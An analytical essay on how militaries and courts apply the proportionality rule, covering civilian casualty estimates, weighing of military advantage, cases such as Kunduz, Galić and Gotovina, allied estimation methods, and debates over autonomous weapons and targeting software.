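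The history of the casualty cut-off gives some support to the first prediction. Peter Gersten recalls that an estimate below the limit was meant to end any argument with the lawyers. One of the Quebec experts similarly worried that checklists can lead commanders to tick the boxes without considering the whole situation. Most of the others thought checklists were worth that risk.

Large casualty estimates seem to have had less influence. In 2003, Donald Rumsfeld approved every high-casualty strike submitted to him, which fits the second prediction, though the weakest cases may never have reached him.

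Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, gives other reasons to expect inflated claims of military advantage. He cites the legal scholar Adil Haque, who argues that commanders tend to overrate the options they already prefer, and Judith Gardam, who thinks the vagueness of the proportionality rule favours the military over civilians. According to Gisel's report, staff who have worked hard to track one person may also go ahead with a strike they should abandon. These points about incentives are sensible, but nobody has measured the effect.

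Gersten's story about Mullah Omar counts against the second prediction. If commanders could always talk up the military advantage, killing the leader of the Taliban should have been easy to justify, yet a lawyer's objection delayed the strike.

Both predictions may be right, for different strikes. When the casualty estimate was below a cut-off, nobody had to argue that the target was worth the harm, so a low estimate could end the discussion. Above the cut-off, staff had to persuade someone senior, which gave them a reason to make the target sound important. The Quebec experts rightly saw the requirement to state the advantage clearly as a benefit of sending decisions upward, but this requirement also rewards persuasive presentation. To find out how much, researchers would have to compare the written cases for striking similar targets whose casualty estimates differed.

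### No common unit

A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal wrote that proportionality is hard to apply because it compares "unlike quantities and values". Philosophers call such values incommensurable, meaning that no single scale measures both. People can still compare them. For example, a patient can decide that a few more months of life aren't worth a painful treatment without converting pain into months, but can't prove to someone else that the answer is correct. Zając thinks that in war, two answers that differ by a factor of ten can sometimes both be plausible.

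Sometimes both the harm and the military advantage can be counted in civilian lives, as when a strike would stop a rocket attack on a town. Someone must still decide whether saving nine people justifies killing eight. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Zając quotes, extends this comparison to soldiers, whose lives he would trade against those of enemy civilians "at roughly one to one". Zając applies the ratio to an American captain who was under fire with two wounded men and fired missiles at a house he knew contained a mother and child. Under that ratio, the strike was permissible if the wounded men would otherwise have died, but it would not have been if the house had contained two mothers and four children. But it is rarely possible to count the lives a strike saves, such as those of soldiers who survive because an enemy command post has stopped transmitting.

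For the ordinary case, lawyers and soldiers have tried several ways of managing without a unit.

One way to weigh civilian harm against military advantage is to compare the strike with earlier ones. Officers train on scenarios and discuss their answers, and the Quebec experts found that this makes an unnatural comparison feel more natural and gives officers a common reference point. Courts handle vague standards in much the same way, but judges can read earlier judgments, while most strike decisions stay secret. Some of the experts wanted states to publish these decisions after a war, while others feared that future enemies would exploit them. The reference point may also differ between militaries, since some experts had put the same hypothetical to several and received radically different answers. One participant described a strike that would kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then leader of Islamic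 State, and two junior commanders, along with about 15 civilians, and saw no clear answer.

Another approach is to rank harm and advantage without measuring them. Wright proposes a grid that labels each as marginal, moderate or substantial. A strike passes if the advantage is substantial and the harm marginal, and fails if the reverse is true. If the labels match, he would allow the strike but advise against it in a counter-insurgency. Zając objects that people will argue about the meaning of "moderate" instead of "excessive". The grid also assumes an exchange rate between harm and advantage, because it treats moderate harm as a match for moderate advantage. Still, anyone using the grid has to write down a judgment about advantage. Some armed forces have used such grids for years, a few with numbers instead of words.

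An exchange rate can also be explicit, with a maximum number of civilian casualties for each type of target. Zając defends a version of this for autonomous weapons.

As a last resort, commanders can rely on common sense and good faith, which the ICRC asks of them in its 1987 commentary. Every other method also depends on these at some point, but on their own they leave commanders a lot of discretion. At a training course in 2007, Wright asked a panel of three specialists whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" meant. Their answers ranged from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that was "clearly unreasonable" or just "unreasonable". A commander could lawfully cause a good deal more harm under the first standard than under the last.

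### One strike or the whole operation

The value of a target depends on the military plan. Zając gives the example of a single tank that hardly matters until it blocks the road chosen for a major offensive. Assessments of military advantage must therefore consider some context, but how much is disputed.

In 1944 the Allies bombed bridges, airfields and fuel dumps around the Pas de Calais to make the Germans expect a landing there rather than in Normandy. Destroying one of those bridges achieved little by itself but may have been worth a great deal as part of the deception. Lawyers often use the case to explain why an attack should be assessed as a whole.

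Noam Neuman, an Israeli military lawyer cited in Gisel's report, goes further and would count the advantage expected from the whole military campaign. Knut Dörmann, of the ICRC, wants "a finite operation with defined limits". According to Wright, US policy lets commanders consider related actions and gains that may come later. He thinks this conflicts with the ICRC commentary, which requires an advantage to be substantial and relatively close.

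The Yugoslavia tribunal took a narrow view of military advantage in its case against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. Prosecutors wanted the judges to assess each shelling and sniping incident separately, and the judges did so for at least one, the shelling of a football tournament. About 200 people were there, including a significant number of soldiers and many children. The majority found that an attack on such a crowd would clearly be expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and did not consider what the attack might have contributed to the siege.

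A commander's rank also affects the judgment. Bohrer and Osiel argue in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels* that proportionality judgments necessarily differ at the tactical, operational and strategic levels. A platoon leader may know only that the tank is shooting at the platoon, while a general knows why the road matters.

A casualty estimate covers a single target, so it is dangerous for a commander to weigh it against the advantage of a whole campaign. Doing so compares a small harm with a very large gain. Suppose a battle for a city involves forty strikes, each with an estimate of eight casualties. If the commander justifies every strike by the value of taking the city, that value is counted forty times. The correct comparison is between taking the city once and 320 casualties. Gillard's rule that harm and advantage need the same basis prohibits weighing the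 whole campaign's advantage against the harm from one strike.

A wider view can also make a strike look worse. In a counter-insurgency, civilian deaths may drive people to join the enemy or stop them passing on information. One of the Quebec experts thought killing the same enemy commander might bring a high advantage in a conventional war but a very low one in a counter-insurgency.

### When the target may not be there

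Suppose the only reason to bomb the command post is to kill a general who works there, and intelligence analysts estimate a 50 per cent chance that he is there tonight. The people in the apartment block are at home whether or not he is there, so the estimate remains eight casualties.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, would discount the general by half. They express the proportionality test as a comparison of two products, each a value multiplied by a probability. An attack is unlawful if

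Σ [V(civ) × P(cd)] is excessive relative to V(de) × P(de)

On the left, V(civ) is the value of each civilian or civilian object at risk and P(cd) is the probability of harming them, summed over all of them. On the right, V(de) is the value of the effect the attacker wants and P(de) is the probability of achieving it. If the commander ordered ten strikes like this one, and the bomb always killed the general when he was there, the average result would be five dead generals and 80 civilian casualties, or 16 casualties per general. A commander who would accept eight casualties for a certain kill has to ask whether 16 would also be acceptable.

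Other lawyers prefer a threshold. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare treats harm as "expected", and advantage as "anticipated", if it is more likely than not. On that reading, a general's presence counts in full if its probability is 51 per cent and not at all if it is 50 per cent. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on cyber operations, records a disagreement about harm. Most of its experts thought that reasonably expected harm counts in full however uncertain it is, while a minority would discount it for uncertainty.

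Schmitt and Schauss side with the minority. They argue that counting unlikely harm in full would restrict attacks too much, while excluding all harm below a probability threshold would disregard real risks to civilians. Their approach also avoids the jump at 50 per cent, which makes it the more sensible guide here.

The strike may fail even if the general is there. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that he is present, an 80 per cent chance that the bomb kills him if he is, and a 50 per cent chance that his death disrupts the defence, because a deputy may take over. The chance of disrupting the defence is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. On average, one strike in five would succeed, with 40 casualties per success. A target file that lists the expected advantage as "will disrupt enemy command" omits these uncertainties.

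The casualty estimate already includes a discount. With a casualty factor of 0.25, four residents in the outer ring count as one casualty. If the staff treat the general's presence and death as certain, they discount the harm but not the advantage.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formula mechanically, because nobody can put an exact value on a general or a family. The probabilities are easier to discuss than the values, and a commander can ask for them. If the general might be staying in a private house, and the chance that he is there is even, a strike is as likely as not to hit a home with no enemy in it. In that case, the duty to verify the target comes before any weighing of harm against advantage.

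### What the surveys found

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on how people make this judgment. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the researchers surveyed 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Participants read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

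The researchers tested whether experts gave similar answers, whether the answers changed with relevant facts, and whether people resisted bias. The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract and, unlike the general public, did well at adjusting their answers to the relevant facts. But neither group came close enough to agreement for the researchers to call their judgments reliable.

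The officers could understand the rule that a more valuable target may justify more harm and still disagree about how much more. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, says they had hoped experts would help them find the "coefficient" that turns military value into a permitted number of casualties, but the experts couldn't.

The level of agreement among Americans differed greatly from that among non-Americans, in both the academic and military samples. Israeli officers also tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers. The institute's article emphasizes this result, but we can't infer from questionnaire answers how either army behaves in war.

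*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024) tested 331 lawyers and legal academics on targeted killings and also found that their judgments responded to relevant facts. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) reports that members of the public on the left and right differed over how many civilian casualties were acceptable, even during the outbreak of the Israel-Hamas war in late 2023. In the last experiment, the researchers told participants that their own political group either opposed or largely accepted civilian casualties. This changed participants' beliefs about their group's views, but not their own views on how many casualties were acceptable. If officers' views are as hard to change, comparing answers in training may do less than the Quebec experts hope, although an instructor has more authority than a poll.

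Some lawyers distrust surveys like these altogether. Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen criticised a different survey for giving too little context and for asking people to judge an attack's consequences instead of what the attacker expected. *"Proportionate" Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*, published in Just Security, is the survey author's reply. The complaint about context is partly fair for any short scenario. A real commander has a target file, a legal adviser and guidance from superiors, which might bring answers closer together, though nobody seems to have tested this.

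Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, concludes that the law should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, questions whether experts can give practical guidance on numbers and turns to virtue ethics, which concerns the character of the person deciding. Either approach might make commanders more careful, but a careful commander who has followed a good process must still decide whether to approve the strike on the command post.

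### Proposals to price or score advantage

Zając wants commanders to make some of these decisions in advance. He is writing about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. He divides the proportionality test into estimating the harm, assessing the military advantage and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He argues that different people can do each part, and that software could estimate the harm. The advantage can almost never be calculated, and he thinks no machine below human-level intelligence could judge whether the harm is excessive.

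His solution is to use the machine only where it doesn't have to make the hard judgments. It could operate where there are no civilians, or attack a specific target for which a commander has recently set a maximum number of casualties. His most controversial suggestion is a "price tag" for whole classes of equipment. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian lives they would sacrifice to destroy a typical tank in a particular sector. That number would reflect only the general benefit of depriving the enemy of a tank, not any special importance a tank had that day, so the machine should usually be more cautious than a person.

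Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar, objects that assigning targets an acceptable number of civilian deaths trivialises the assessment, and Louise Doswald-Beck says no one can state that a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Zając agrees that no exact number is correct, but he expects reasonable people to accept that killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is nearly always excessive and that killing one usually isn't. That is probably true, but commanders would still have to choose a number between one and a hundred, and the survey suggests that their choices would differ widely.

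He also compares price tags with medical triage, in which doctors follow rules that specialists prepared beforehand. Triage is easier because it compares patients with other patients. The casualty cut-off might be a better comparison, and a price tag could become an allowance in the same way. Zając admits that a machine may attack a tank its crew has abandoned, in which case the civilians die for almost no advantage, but he replies that people make this mistake too.

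Software could also help a human commander, either by recommending a verdict or by only supplying information, and the difference matters. A program that labelled a strike "proportionate" would have to learn from past decisions, and Zając doubts that lawyers and ethicists could supply enough correctly solved cases. He is surely right, given how much the experts disagreed. The program would copy how the particular officers it learned from weighed civilian harm against military advantage, and its label would make their judgment look like a finding.

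A program that reported how often the general visits the command post, or how quickly the enemy replaced his predecessor, would leave the judgment to the commander, but what it omitted could still bias the decision. If it listed every radio message from the post but didn't mention the deputy who could take over, the general would look more valuable than he was.

There is a good case for describing advantage more systematically. Chapa (2024), writing from the US Air Force, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* that militaries have a moral duty, where possible, to help commanders predict both the good and the harm an operation will do. The psychologist Paul Slovic and Amichai Cohen, quoted in Quist's *The Problem with Proportionality in War*, warn that relying too much on gut instinct and emotion exposes proportionality decisions to strong biases. Staff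 could also check a written forecast of advantage against past results. If earlier strikes on command posts disrupted the enemy for two hours, staff shouldn't forecast a week of disruption from the next one.

A single score for advantage would be a mistake, though. It would look as reliable as the casualty estimate despite being mostly opinion, and staff who wanted a strike approved could raise it. A commander given a number for each side might also treat the comparison as arithmetic. It would be safer to require a short statement of the intended effect, its probability and how long it should last. The commander would then know that bombing the post has a one-in-five chance of disrupting the defence for perhaps a day, and would have to decide whether that was worth eight casualties.

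## The reasonable military commander and standard procedures

If the commander approves the strike on the command post, a prosecutor may later have to decide whether the approval was lawful, which means asking what a reasonable military commander would have concluded that night. In the US forces, such a commander would normally have had an estimate from the standard five-level procedure, so the prosecutor also needs to know how much the procedure proves.

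### Whose judgment sets the standard

The best-known statement of the standard comes from the committee that advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on NATO's 1999 bombing. In its 2000 report, the committee thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh military advantage against injury to civilians in the same way, or that commanders from different armies would always agree in close cases. It suggested leaving this judgment to the "reasonable military commander", and expected such commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

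The phrase predates the committee and goes back at least to the 1970s, according to *Empathy at War*, a book chapter on the standard. The chapter argues that whoever applies the test must see the situation as the commander saw it, not just ask whether the strike seems reasonable. This is fair to the commander, but an investigator who adopts only the commander's point of view may give too little weight to that of the people in the apartment block.

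In *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the ICTY judges who tried Galić for the siege of Sarajevo worded the proportionality test without mentioning commanders. They asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who drew sensibly on the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. If so, the attack is unlawful.

Henderson and Reece (2021), in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, call the reasonable military commander standard "objective but qualified". It is objective because a commander doesn't meet it just by sincerely believing that eight casualties were acceptable. It is qualified because the hypothetical commander has a real commander's training and experience, and only the information reasonably available at the time. They add that "reasonable military commander" describes how to judge a decision,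 and doesn't mean that only commanders have to obey the proportionality rule.

### Judging the decision without hindsight

The Galić judges confirmed that the proportionality test depends on what the attacker expected. They cited Germany's declaration, made when it joined the Protocol, that nobody should judge an attacker's decisions with hindsight.

One attack the NATO committee examined shows how much can depend on timing. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. According to General Wesley Clark, then NATO's supreme commander in Europe, a train came into view with less than a second to go, too late to divert the bomb. The pilot circled back and aimed a second bomb at the far end of the bridge. It hit the train again, because the first impact had pushed the train forward and smoke and cloud covered the bridge. At least ten people died.

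Dropping the second bomb was a separate decision, made with more information. If Clark's account is right, nobody could have called off the first bomb after seeing the train. By the time of the second, the pilot knew a damaged train was on the bridge, and a reasonable person might have asked whether the bridge had to be destroyed in the next few minutes. The committee included the attack among the five most problematic incidents it found, but did not think any of them required an investigation by the prosecutor.

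Proving a crime takes more than showing that a decision was unreasonable. The Galić judges held that prosecutors must prove that the attacker acted wilfully and knew of the circumstances that made excessive casualties likely. They counted recklessness as wilful, but not negligence. A commander who carelessly failed to notice the apartment block may therefore have broken the proportionality rule without committing a crime, so an acquittal doesn't show that a commander acted reasonably.

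### Following the procedure

A completed estimate is useful evidence in the commander's favor. It shows that someone looked for civilians, compared weapons and forecast the harm, which is a large part of making reasonable use of information.

A commander can complete the whole procedure and still act unreasonably. Suppose an estimate of eight civilian casualties assumes the usual night-time population density, and an hour before the strike a drone operator reports that families from the next street are sheltering in the block's stairwells. The worksheet still shows eight, but a reasonable commander would ask for a new estimate. Pointing to the old worksheet afterwards would be a poor defence.

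The estimate also can't show that the commander considered the military advantage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe their method as a way to help commanders comply with the law of war. In an appendix on cyber operations and similar methods, they write that the need to estimate harm is "separate and distinct from proportionality analysis". A prosecutor who finds a flawless worksheet in the file would still have to look for evidence that the commander weighed those eight casualties against the value of the command post.

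### Skipping the procedure

The same instruction says that US regional commanders "must apply" the method when they evaluate proportionality. A US officer who ignores it may therefore be disobeying an order, but that doesn't make the strike disproportionate. The Joint Chiefs leave commanders' legal duties unchanged, and they also write that the method "should not be construed as state practice" for the purposes of customary law. Customary law develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, and the United States is saying that it uses the method for other reasons, such as efficiency.

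This position suits a government that wants to be free to change its procedures, but it is also sensible. If the law required the American method, an army that estimated harm differently would break the law even when its forecasts were better. US forces sometimes attack without a formal estimate. In 2015 they had no joint method for estimating the harm from cyber operations, although the proportionality rule applied to those too. The Joint Chiefs also warn that the method shouldn't be the sole reason for delaying fire on a lawful target.

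Even so, a commander who skips the estimate may have to explain why. An article in Just Security argues that commanders must do everything feasible to verify that an attack will be proportionate, and that this seems to mean they must hold fire if they try to verify it and cannot. Otherwise, a commander would have less reason to find out who lives in the apartment block, because not knowing would leave them free to attack.

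A missing collateral damage estimate matters more when the commander had time to get one. If an enemy command post will still be there in the morning and a trained analyst is available, a commander who doesn't ask for an estimate will struggle to show that they did everything feasible. The omission may prove very little if the post is directing fire onto the commander's own troops. For a planned strike, then, skipping the procedure is stronger evidence that the commander acted unreasonably than following it is that they acted reasonably.

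### What the colonel knew at Kunduz

On 4 September 2009 a German colonel serving with NATO forces near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, ordered an airstrike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The tankers had become stuck in a riverbed, and local people had come to collect fuel. Meloni (2021), in *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights*, writes that the strike killed and injured around a hundred civilians.

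The colonel had video from American aircraft, which showed people around the tankers but not who they were. An informant told him repeatedly by telephone that they were all insurgents. The aircrew offered to fly low over the site first as a warning, but the colonel declined.

Germany's federal prosecutor opened a criminal investigation in March 2010 and closed it the next month. Verfassungsblog (2021) reports that the case was closed because the colonel had been unaware that civilians were near the target. This was decisive because German law treats a disproportionate attack as a war crime only if the attacker is certain that it will cause excessive harm. An officer who wrongly but honestly believes that everyone at the river is an insurgent doesn't meet that condition. The condition doesn't depend on whether a reasonable officer would have trusted the informant or accepted the offer of a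 warning flight.

Abdul Hanan, whose two sons died in the strike, asked a Düsseldorf court to order either charges or further investigation. The prosecutor replied that investigators had taken all the necessary steps. The court dismissed Hanan's motion in February 2011, as the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Hanan v. Germany* records, and he later also failed at the Federal Constitutional Court.

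In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice, hearing a civil claim for compensation, came closer than any other German court to applying the reasonable commander standard. It ruled that the colonel had not breached his duties, because he could not have recognised that civilians were present even by using every source he had. This goes further than the prosecutor's reason for closing the case, since it covers what the colonel could have known as well as what he did know. The ruling can still be criticised, because a low pass by the aircraft might have scattered the crowd whether or not they were civilians.

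Hanan had meanwhile complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the court held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths, partly because it had kept exclusive jurisdiction over serious crimes by its troops and the Afghan authorities had no legal power to act. But the judges unanimously found that the German investigation had been good enough. They reviewed only the investigation and didn't decide whether the strike was proportionate. In *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021), the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) found the result disappointing but considered the duty to investigate significant for military operations abroad.

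A better estimate of the blast would hardly have helped the people at the river, as with the misidentified targets in Iraq and Syria. The rulings on the colonel's conduct depended on what he knew and could have learned about the crowd, not on how well he followed a formula.

### The 200-metre margin in Gotovina

In August 1995 the Croatian army shelled four towns while retaking the Krajina region from Serb forces. When the tribunal tried General Ante Gotovina, the judges had to decide whether the army had aimed at military targets or at the towns themselves. They tried to answer this with a number, which makes the case a useful warning even though the question is different from proportionality.

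The trial judges assumed that artillery fired at the four towns had a range of error of 200 metres. According to the ICTY appeal judges, they then treated every impact more than 200 metres from a legitimate target as evidence of an unlawful attack. They also found that the Croatian army couldn't spot moving targets in the towns, such as police vehicles, so they ruled out fire at such targets as a lawful explanation for the distant impacts.

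In November 2012 the appeal judges held unanimously that the 200-metre standard was an error. Nothing in the trial judgment indicated that any evidence supported such a margin. A majority then acquitted Gotovina and a second general, Mladen Markač, on all counts. The acquittals overturned trial findings that *The International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia* (2013), a note from the American Society of International Law, describes as unanimous.

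Two of the five appeal judges dissented strongly, according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting. Carmel Agius accused the majority of assessing the evidence piece by piece instead of as a whole. Fausto Pocar argued that the majority had used the wrong legal standards to evaluate the 200-metre issue, and that their analysis was so thin that it raised more questions than it answered.

They disagreed partly about how much of the case depended on the margin. If all of it did, rejecting the margin meant acquittal, but if the margin was only one of several pieces of evidence, judges could reject it and still convict.

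A single margin was a poor choice in any case, because the accuracy of artillery varies with the weapon and the range. Even an accurate margin would be a poor way to separate well-aimed shells from the rest. If 90 per cent of well-aimed shells landed within 200 metres of their target, about ten of every hundred that a careful crew fired at a barracks would still land farther away. A few craters beyond the margin would therefore not show that the crew had been careless, though forty in a hundred would need explaining.

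Courts can still use numbers under the ruling, as long as they show where a number comes from and what it measures. A commander who relies on a tested radius is in a better position than the trial judges were, because the makers of the tables can explain how they derived it. But a limit on acceptable casualties has no similar derivation, so a prosecutor couldn't prove that a strike was excessive just by showing that the estimate exceeded such a limit.

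### When everyone uses the same tool

Real commanders inevitably influence what people expect of the hypothetical reasonable commander. If every officer trains on the same method, a court may well conclude that an officer who relied on it acted as any reasonable colleague would have. The American disclaimer wouldn't prevent this, because it says only that the method isn't law.

Some of this influence is welcome. A commander who guesses a bomb's reach when tested tables are available is careless, and wide use of the tables makes that easier to see. The influence becomes harmful when every user overlooks the same thing. The US method leaves out secondary explosions, so a commander might come to regard ignoring them as normal. But if the commander has intelligence that ammunition is stored in the basement of the command post, a secondary explosion is foreseeable and the commander has to consider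 it. The Galić test guards against this oversight to some extent, because "the information available" includes whatever the commander knows that the tool leaves out.

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects AI to change the law itself. Much of targeting law is open-ended and leaves commanders wide discretion, but AI systems need precise parameters, so someone has to translate the legal rules into data and code, turning qualitative judgments into quantities. As armed forces come to depend on these systems, targeting becomes more mechanical, which Vestner calls mechanisation. He argues that the vague parts of the law then plausibly take on more definite and objective meanings, which he calls objectivisation.

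This is quite likely for the forecast of harm, and the five-level method had already moved far in that direction without AI. It is less convincing for judging what is "excessive". A programmer could enter a limit of eight casualties for a command post, and the system would apply it consistently, but the limit would still be somebody's opinion, and other states would have no obligation to adopt it. The more realistic danger is that officers will forget that someone chose the number. Vestner himself warns that people may rely too heavily on AI recommendations.

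Jensen (2020), writing about autonomous weapons in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the rules on precautions prescribe an analysis but don't say that a human has to perform it. If a machine could one day do the analysis at least as well as a person, he sees nothing in those rules to forbid it. The ICRC, which he quotes, thinks instead that the rules call for judgments about the particular situation by the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that AI systems must leave them able to make those judgments.

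Jensen's argument is strongest for choosing between weapons, where someone can check the machine's output against tests. It is weaker for deciding whether eight casualties are too many, because officers disagree about such questions.

### Fixing the questions instead of the answer

A standard procedure can guide commanders without deciding for them whether harm is excessive. Wright reviewed the commentaries, scholarship and court decisions and concluded that nobody can define "excessive". In Iraq he had also seen commanders, lawyers and staff officers act in good faith without adequate institutional standards to guide them. He therefore proposes a seven-step targeting method that any state or armed group could follow, and includes the question of excessive harm as part of it. He combines this method with a "subjective-objective" standard, which considers both the commander's own assessment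 and that of a reasonable commander.

The case for a fixed method is strongest when people are tired, rushed or new to the job. Following set steps makes them less likely to forget a question and leaves a record for anyone who reviews the decision. Two commanders who followed the same steps might still disagree about the command post, but a reviewer could see whether they disagreed about the facts, the likely advantage or how much harm that advantage justified.

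One of the Quebec experts worried about box-ticking, and that worry applies to these steps too, so commanders should probably have to give reasons as well as answers. A commander can write "not excessive" in seconds, and a reviewer learns nothing from it. Explaining why a strike couldn't wait until morning, for example, is much harder to do without having thought about it.

### Who can review the decision

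The commander's superiors and military investigators, who can see the target file, usually review a strike first. National prosecutors and courts may follow, and then perhaps an international criminal court or a human rights court. Each has a different task. A criminal court decides whether a person is guilty, and the International Criminal Court can convict only if the harm was "clearly excessive", a stricter standard than the Protocol's. In the Kunduz case, the European Court of Human Rights reviewed only the investigation.

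Campaigners and United Nations inquiries examine many more strikes than the courts do, but Townley points out that they often lack the military's targeting data. They therefore tend to judge an attack by its effects, although the legal test is what the commander expected. A government can reply that outsiders don't know what the commander knew and still refuse to disclose it, so secrecy about the estimate protects careless commanders as well as careful ones.

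Court rulings on proportionality are scarce. Henderson and Reece discuss three judgments by the Yugoslavia tribunal and find little guidance in any of them. In the first, the judges did not need a detailed analysis, and in Galić they applied the test with little explanation.

In the third, *Prlić*, the trial judges considered the destruction of the Old Bridge at Mostar by Bosnian Croat forces. They found that the bridge was essential to the opposing army and that its loss cut off practically all of that army's supplies. A majority nevertheless held that the harm to civilians was disproportionate, because the bridge's destruction deprived people of a route for food and medicine and had a serious psychological effect on the city's Muslims.

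Henderson and Reece think the judges were wrong. In their view, stress and inconvenience don't count as incidental harm, and although the shortages might have led to deaths or injuries, the judges didn't identify any. They also complain that the judges hardly compared the harm with the military advantage, which the judges had just described as very large. Three of the accused challenged the finding, but the appeal judges decided the issue on other grounds and never ruled on proportionality.

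## How NATO, Britain, France and the Netherlands estimate harm

Most of America's European allies estimate civilian harm with the American method or something very close to it. NATO has a six-phase targeting cycle like the American one, and in January 2011 it issued its own estimation method. The EU's military staff drew on parts of that method for an annex to the European External Action Service's *Avoiding and Minimizing Collateral Damage in EU-led Military Operations Concept* (2016). France's version is *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), published by CICDE, the French armed forces' doctrine centre. The EU and French documents both have five levels, radii and hazard areas like those in the American method.

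### Same words, different limits

CICDE calls the French method "totally interoperable" with those of the United States and NATO. That is true of the steps, but a "low" result can stand for different risks. The American limit at levels 1 to 3 is a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. In France the Defence Staff sets the limit for each theatre, and the doctrine gives 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent as examples. If a hundred people stood at the edge of the circle, a 10 per cent limit would allow about ten casualties on average, while a 0.1 per cent limit would allow about one casualty in every ten such strikes. A French general reading an American worksheet therefore needs to know whose limit the analyst used.

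Under French doctrine, voluntary human shields are also counted unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, whereas the Americans leave them out. Civilians who gather at a site to discourage an attack, without blocking anyone's forces, keep their protection and are counted. The doctrine also calls for "a particular effort" to estimate indirect harm, and gives the example of a strike on a power plant that supplies a hospital.

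In the letter that introduces the doctrine, CICDE's deputy director describes the method as a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework". Commanders use the estimate to see what harm to expect and which of them has the authority to decide, but it neither authorises nor forbids a strike. Under the doctrine, however, anyone who fails to follow the procedure could face severe military or criminal penalties. A French commander may therefore disagree with what the estimate seems to recommend, but risks punishment for skipping it.

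The EU concept is stricter than the American instruction in a few places. It requires at least two different means of identifying a target, unless someone is watching the target continuously. If the target's location is uncertain, the analyst treats the target as a circle with that uncertainty as its radius. Read literally, this adds the location error to the weapon's own error in full, which gives a larger circle than the American formula. Like the American method, the annex covers only a weapon's primary effects. It adds that secondary effects "need to be analysed" but doesn't explain how.

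The annex contains no casualty cut-off. Each operation's plan specifies who may approve a strike at each level. If the expected damage exceeds a commander's authority, the request goes to a higher level, possibly as far as the Political and Security Committee, a body of member states' ambassadors. For politically important targets that nobody has approved in advance, the commander must give the committee the estimate, the legal and political considerations and "a full understanding of the military advantage". That is more than the American worksheet requires, although ambassadors would presumably need more explanation of the military advantage than a general would.

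### The red card

In a coalition, one country often plans a strike and another carries it out. The Dutch commission of inquiry into the Hawija bombing (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025) explains that all members of the coalition against Islamic State followed American targeting doctrine. American staff developed the planned targets and estimated the collateral damage, and a coalition board approved the strikes. Each country then applied its own rules of engagement to decide whether its aircraft would take part.

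An officer known as the red card holder made that decision. He could refuse a strike or have it changed, for instance by moving it to another time of day. The EU annex provides for the same post and lets its holder stop the process at any point.

The Dutch red card holders at the air operations centre in Qatar could accept strikes up to "CDE 5 Low". They had to refuse anything higher or consult their superiors. The Dutch understood "5 Low" to mean damage to buildings but no civilian casualties, which was correct only because the American cut-off for civilian casualties was zero. If the cut-off had been higher, the Dutch officers would have had to rely on a separate instruction, given orally to the detachment commander, to cause no civilian casualties.

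The Dutch sometimes refused missions. One participant recalled that the Netherlands, after consulting The Hague, declined a proposed strike on a chlorine gas plant that was rated "CDE 5 High". In May 2015 the Dutch turned down another mission because extra video showed civilians near the target. The commission found no record of anyone using a red card during an actual attack.

In both refusals, the officers could see a sign of danger. An error is much harder to catch when the estimate makes a strike look safe. Suppose American staff overlook civilians at one target in ten. If Dutch officers with their own sources make the same mistake equally often, but for unrelated reasons, both will overlook civilians at only one target in a hundred. If the Dutch officers have only the American file, they will miss any civilians left out of it, and the rate will stay at one in ten.

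The Dutch were close to that second position. The United States shared its most sensitive intelligence within the Five Eyes, an alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Dutch red card holders got a limited view of it only when they had to accept or refuse. These holders were pilots. Until May 2015 a single officer did the job, working about 16 hours a day without days off. Their legal adviser was in Jordan because of the same intelligence restrictions, and no Dutch intelligence specialist joined them until 2016.

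Denmark sent a red card holder, a lawyer and an intelligence officer to Qatar from the start. A Danish officer told the commission that when Denmark refused missions, it was usually because the intelligence officer considered the information too poor. The Danes were still using other people's intelligence, but they judged its quality as well as reading the result.

With a national veto, a country can refuse a strike because it accepts less civilian harm than its allies do, or none at all, even if they all agree on the estimate. The veto is a poor check on whether the estimate is right, unless the country sends someone who can question the inputs.

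### Hawija

In December 2014 American analysts located a group of warehouses in the Iraqi town of Hawija where Islamic State was building car bombs. They also listed the site as a weapons store. The warehouses stood in an industrial zone, with three residential districts in a half-circle around it. People also lived in the zone itself, including families who had fled from elsewhere.

Between December and April, analysts examined 13 sets of images and saw activity inside the site in only three. The commission couldn't establish how long anyone had watched the site, or whether they had studied the neighbourhood as well as the warehouses. The CIA confirmed the target using four human sources, but noted "the potential for collateral damage based on the adjacent residential neighbourhood".

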